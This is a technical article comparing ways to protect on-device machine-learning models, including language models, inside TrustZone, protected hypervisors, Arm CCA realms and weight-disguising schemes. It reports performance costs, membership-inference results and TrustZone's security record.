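TrustZone could already hold small networks in full by 2020, contrary to the second half of premise 4, which says it cannot hold the whole network. In *Offline Model Guard*, Bayerl, Frassetto and colleagues (2020) ran a protected keyword recogniser in real time on a HiKey 960, the same board that Mo and colleagues used for DarkneTZ. LeNet is about 192 kilobytes, so the 14 MiB available to TrustZone on that board could hold more than 70 copies of it.

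Larger networks faced three obstacles: too little secure memory, slow computation in the secure world and no access to the device's accelerator.

### Memory, processor and accelerator

The secure world typically has 10 to 32 MB of memory, according to *ASGARD* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2025). A language model with 8 billion weights needs about 8 GB, even at one byte per weight. TrustZone can protect that much memory, but only in a few regions (typically eight), and each region must be physically contiguous. Manufacturers therefore have the device reserve its secure memory at startup.

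Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *FlexServe* that permanently reserving 8 GB for the secure world cut the throughput of a database in the normal world from 1,546 to 883 transactions per second. Reserving the memory only when needed is slow because Linux first has to move other programs' data out of it. On a board with 16 GB, reserving it took 6.44 seconds, compared with 0.56 seconds for 8 GB of ordinary memory.

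The secure world uses the same processor cores as the normal world, so computation there is not inherently slow, and Liu and colleagues saw only a small slowdown for a network that fitted. But loading a large model into the secure world is slow. In *TZ-LLM*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) started an 8-billion-parameter model there from scratch and waited 11.6 seconds before it could process anything. Preparing the software took 2.3 seconds, reserving memory took up to 4.2 seconds, decryption took 0.9 seconds, and reading the file from storage took most of the rest.

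The accelerator makes the largest difference for language models. On many phones it is a neural processing unit (NPU), a dedicated AI chip. Manufacturers assign it to the normal world because ordinary apps need it, for example to improve photographs. Moving its driver into the secure world would add code that could contain flaws, about 60,000 lines for the NPU that Wang and colleagues used. Without the NPU, their model took 164 seconds to read a 512-token prompt. The NPU made reading the prompt 12.5 times as fast but writing the answer only 1.3 times as fast, because producing one token at a time leaves most of the NPU idle.

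### Whole language models in TrustZone

TZ-LLM, the system that Wang and colleagues built, loads the model while it is already computing. This is possible because a language model always uses its layers in the same order:

1. The trusted application reserves some secure memory, then loads and decrypts the first layers.
2. While those layers process the prompt, it extends the same stretch of memory and loads the next ones.
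3. When a layer needs the NPU, the ordinary driver in the normal world schedules the job. A driver of about 1,000 lines in the secure world blocks the normal world's access to the NPU, checks that no earlier job is still running and starts the job itself.
4. After the answer, the trusted application frees the memory from the last layer backwards, so that the remainder stays unbroken. If memory is plentiful, it keeps the first layers for next time.

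Wang and colleagues tested four models with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters on an Orange Pi 5 Plus, a development board with 16 GB of memory. They compared TZ-LLM with an unprotected system that also loads the model from storage for each request. On three sets of realistic tasks, TZ-LLM's first token took 5.2 to 28.3% longer on average, and the rest of the answer came 1.3 to 4.9% more slowly.

The delay depends on the length of the prompt. With 128 tokens, the first token took up to 55.3% longer. With shorter prompts, TZ-LLM can reserve memory and decrypt while it reads from storage, and with longer ones it can do much of this work during the computation. With prompts of medium length, less of the work overlaps with other steps. The comparison also assumes that the unprotected app does not keep its model in memory. Compared with an app that does, TZ-LLM was slower to the first token by a factor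 of up to 8.5, but only 13 to 19% slower for prompts of 512 tokens.

FlexServe does not need one continuous block of memory. A small monitor, running at a higher privilege than the normal operating system, removes individual pages of memory from that system's address map. The secure world can then use pages scattered anywhere in memory, and the normal operating system can request them back without being able to read them. The monitor also controls access to the NPU. Wu and colleagues report that FlexServe produces the first token 10 times as fast as a plain TrustZone design, and 2.4 times as fast as a design that also loads layers during computation and uses the NPU. Ordinary apps kept 97.2% of their performance.

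Wang and colleagues had rejected this method because the extra address map slowed ordinary apps by 2.0% on average and 9.8% at worst, even when nobody was using the language model. FlexServe avoids this idle slowdown by switching the map off between requests. But Wu and colleagues assume that the device starts with an honest operating system that an attacker compromises only later. That assumption fits malware better than an attacker who owns the phone and can install a modified system before booting it.

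Both systems show that the memory and accelerator limits came from how manufacturers configure devices and from missing software. The hardware on these boards could already protect a model hundreds of times larger than the 14 MiB available to DarkneTZ.

### A protected virtual machine with its own accelerator

ASGARD, a system by Moon and colleagues, runs the entire model outside the secure world, in a virtual machine on the normal side of the device. A virtual machine is a software-defined computer with its own operating system. A small program called a hypervisor controls which memory each virtual machine and the main operating system can reach. ASGARD builds on protected KVM, a hypervisor for Android devices that prevents the main operating system from reading a protected virtual machine's memory.

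Earlier protected machines of this kind could use only the main processor. ASGARD adds the NPU by assigning it to the protected machine for one inference at a time. During the inference, the hypervisor hides the NPU's controls from the main operating system and lets the NPU access only the protected machine's memory. It resets the NPU before returning it, so that no trace of the model remains.

The NPU cannot perform every operation in a network. Each time it reaches one it cannot perform, it has to interrupt the processor through the main operating system. Moon and colleagues therefore regrouped the operations to reduce these interruptions, which fell from 13 to 2 in one object detector.

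The ASGARD tests used a board with an RK3588S, an Arm chip that uses the older Armv8 design. Image classification with MobileNetV1 took 2.01% longer than without protection. In a second test, six networks ran between 1.36% faster and 6.07% slower. Without the regrouping, the slowest case took 33.88% longer. The end-to-end measurement leaves out the time to pass the image into the virtual machine and the answer back.

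If the device supports such a hypervisor, the slowdown is so small that performance is no longer a reason to hide only the last layer of image classifiers like those in the DarkneTZ experiments.

### Realms and what they do for membership

Arm has designed a successor for this purpose, the Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA). It adds protected virtual machines called realms, which can grow as long as the device has free memory. The processor checks every memory access against a table of owners, so neither the normal world nor TrustZone's secure world can read a realm's memory.

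Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues (2025), including Hamed Haddadi, one of the researchers behind DarkneTZ, tested this design in *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection*. They ran eight models in simulated realms, from a 9 MB AlexNet to a 1.2 GB chat model. A complete inference took 17 to 22% more processor instructions than in an ordinary virtual machine. A realm also contains its own operating system, so even the 9 MB AlexNet needed a 300 MB virtual machine.

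Instruction counts are a poor substitute for running time because some instructions take much longer than others. *OpenCCA* (2025) rejects them as a measure of speed and offers software that imitates CCA on an existing board. Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) used that software in *AgenTEE* and measured less than 5.15% extra running time for assistants based on language models. This figure is also an estimate, because the board lacks some of CCA's hardware checks.

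Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues also measured how much a realm helps against membership inference. They used the attack of Zhang and colleagues on an AlexNet and a ResNet18, with three datasets and three amounts of data for training the attack. The attacker could read the whole network when it ran in the normal world, but received only the predicted class when the network ran in a realm.

| Network and data | Attack success, whole network readable | Attack success, whole network hidden |
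|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 71.8% | 68.9% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 84.0% | 76.0% |
| AlexNet, CelebA (faces) | 84.9% | 69.0% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 70.0% | 68.9% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 91.9% | 85.8% |
| ResNet18, CelebA | 84.1% | 81.4% |

These results assume an attacker with as much data as the network was trained on. Hiding every layer lowered the attack's success by an average of 8.9 percentage points for AlexNet and 3.3 for ResNet18.

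Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues report an average drop of 8.3 points across all their tests, with 12.4 for AlexNet and 4.2 for ResNet18. The ResNet18 figure leaves out one of the nine results, and including it gives 4.8. The averages also include attacks that had too little data to work properly. With less data, the label-only attack on AlexNet for CIFAR-100 fell from 76.0% to exactly 50.0%, although the network leaked as much as before. In another case, the attacker who could read everything did worse than the one who saw only labels. The first attacker could have ignored the extra information, so the attack must have been badly trained.

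The attack's remaining accuracy matters more than how far it fell. An attacker who saw only the labels ResNet18 predicted was still right about membership 85.8% of the time on CIFAR-100. TZ-LLM, ASGARD and every other design that hides a whole model have the same limit, because the app still has to return answers. Hiding the whole model protects the weights far better than it protects membership, because a thief has only the access that Zhang and colleagues tested as full shielding, which produced poor copies.

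### Disguising every weight

A developer can also disguise the weights and run the computation outside the TEE. *Amulet* describes a system that does this for the whole network and enters the TEE only twice per inference, once to disguise the input and once to recover the answer.

For a layer that multiplies an input X by weights W, the TEE draws secret tables of random numbers Q and S and releases only

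disguised weights = Q⁻¹WS

For each inference, it also draws a fresh mask T and sends out (X − T)Q. The graphics chip multiplies the two, Q cancels, and adding TWS, which the TEE has prepared in a disguised form, leaves XWS. The disguise S then carries over to the next layer. (The full scheme multiplies everything by one more secret table.)

Suppose W, Q and S are single numbers instead of tables, with W = 3, Q = 2 and S = 4. The disguised weight is 3 × 4 / 2 = 6. For an input of 5 and a mask of 1, the TEE sends out (5 − 1) × 2 = 8. The graphics chip calculates 8 × 6 = 48 and adds the prepared value, 1 × 3 × 4 = 12, to get 60. Dividing by 4 gives 15, the correct product of 5 and 3.

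Functions such as replacing negative numbers with zero do not fit this pattern, so Amulet turns them into operations on much larger tables. This increases the stored size of ResNet-18 by 32% and ResNet-152 by 204%. Inference took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as on an unprotected graphics chip. These times exclude preparing fresh masks, because the device can do this while idle. Preparation takes about 0.7 seconds per inference for the small version of the language model GPT-2. The tests ran on a laptop with Intel's SGX and an NVIDIA graphics card, so the system's performance with TrustZone is still unknown.

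Amulet comes with a proof that the disguised weights reveal nothing about the real ones. The proof cannot hold exactly, because multiplying a matrix by invertible matrices never changes its number of independent rows. For example, a layer of all-zero weights would still be all zero after the disguise. This reveals little about the individual weights of an ordinary trained layer, but it is a reason to test the scheme against determined attackers. *Game of Arrows* (2025), which introduced the ArrowMatch attack, broke every earlier lightweight scheme it examined, recovering private weights with over 98% accuracy.

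### The options compared

The slowdowns below were measured on different devices and models and against different baselines, so a smaller slowdown does not show that a design is faster.

| Design | What it hides | Measured slowdown | Test hardware | Membership | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkneTZ, last layer only | One layer | About 3% more processor time | HiKey 960 with TrustZone | Exposed layers and answers still leak | Most are readable |
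| TEESlice | All privately trained weights | 1.4 to 12 times as long as on an unprotected graphics chip | Desktop with SGX and a graphics card | Answers still leak | The public ones are readable |
| TZ-LLM | Whole model | First token 5–28% later, then 1–5% slower | Orange Pi 5 Plus with TrustZone and an NPU | Answers still leak | Hidden, but a thief can learn from answers |
| ASGARD | Whole model | From 1% faster to 6% slower | RK3588S board with a protected hypervisor and an NPU | Answers still leak | Hidden, but a thief can learn from answers |
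| CCA realm | Whole model | 17–22% more instructions | Simulator | Answers still leak | Hidden, but a thief can learn from answers |
| Amulet | Whole model, by disguise | 2.8 to 4.8 times as long | Laptop with SGX and a graphics card | Answers still leak | Hidden if the disguise holds |

### Where last-layer shielding is still the affordable option

CCA is not yet an option for developers whose models have to run on customers' phones. For servers, Microsoft has built CCA into its Cobalt 200 chip and opened an early preview of virtual machines that run on it (Microsoft, 2026). *RealmEye* (2026), from August, still describes CCA hardware as commercially unavailable, which is out of date for servers.

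ASGARD and TZ-LLM work on existing chips, but both require changes to software below the app level. ASGARD needs a hypervisor that controls the NPU's access to memory and can reset it. Moon and colleagues examined Google's Pixel 6 and found that ASGARD could be ported to it, though resetting the phone's accelerator would require a request to the secure world. A phone manufacturer could make such changes, but an app developer usually cannot.

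An app developer may not be able to use DarkneTZ either. As Linaro points out, the platform's vendor usually owns the secure world and decides which trusted applications may run there. Shielding only the last layers takes less memory than protecting the whole model, but it still requires the vendor's permission.

Shielding only the last layers therefore remains the less demanding choice mainly on devices whose maker allows trusted applications but offers only a few megabytes of secure memory and no protected virtual machines. Older phones, cameras and inexpensive Linux boards can fall into this group. Even on these devices, the developer should first check whether the whole network would fit once compressed. ResNet18 has 11.2 million weights and biases, which take about 43 MiB at four bytes each but less than 11 MiB at one byte each. The HiKey's 14 MiB would then leave about 3 MiB for code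 and activations, which may just be enough for small images. A version of VGG-16 with 19 million weights would not fit even at one byte each, but its last layer would.

Devices with tens of kilobytes of secure memory have the same problem on a smaller scale. LeNet needs about 48 kilobytes at one byte per weight, so some of these devices could hold all of it and others could hold only its last layers.

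The second half of premise 4 is therefore still true for medium-sized networks on devices with small, fixed secure memory. It is false for small networks and no longer true of Arm devices in general.

### The security record of TrustZone

TZ-LLM and DarkneTZ both depend on the secure world not leaking data. ASGARD runs its model outside the secure world but has the same dependence, because on these chips the secure world can also read the hypervisor's memory. CCA removes this dependence by blocking the secure world from accessing realms, but the developer still has to trust Arm's hardware and the firmware that manages the realms.

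*Understanding the Prevailing Security Vulnerabilities in TrustZone-assisted TEE Systems* (Cerdeira, Santos and colleagues, 2020) reviewed the systems that manufacturers build on TrustZone and found that attackers had repeatedly exploited security flaws in them, with severe consequences on several platforms. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), a survey, also describes side channels, which leak secrets through effects such as the use of shared processor caches, and hardware faults that software can induce. It lists countermeasures, such as clearing shared processor structures whenever the device switches between the secure and normal worlds.

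Researchers are still finding flaws in trusted applications. *TÄMU* (2026) reports 17 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 11 of them and attributes the lack of earlier testing partly to manufacturers keeping the code closed.

The secure world can still be a better place for a model than the normal one. Wu and colleagues put the Linux kernel at 40 million lines of code and 9,756 reported vulnerabilities, while the secure operating system that Wang and colleagues used has about 17,000 lines. But moving a whole model into the secure world adds code there. Wang and colleagues limited their changes to the secure operating system to about 100 lines and ran the NPU driver and the language model with fewer privileges, so that a flaw in either would not expose other trusted applications.

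None of these systems is designed to stop side channels. Wang and colleagues note that TZ-LLM exposes the model's layer sizes and NPU job durations to the normal world, which may reveal the model's design but not its weights. They knew of no public case of a side channel revealing the weights of an on-device language model.

The security record also helps explain why secure memory is small. According to Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues, manufacturers limit its size and its access to graphics chips to give attackers fewer openings in such a privileged part of the device. Enlarging the secure world for a language model puts everything else stored there at greater risk, including the keys that protect the user's other data.
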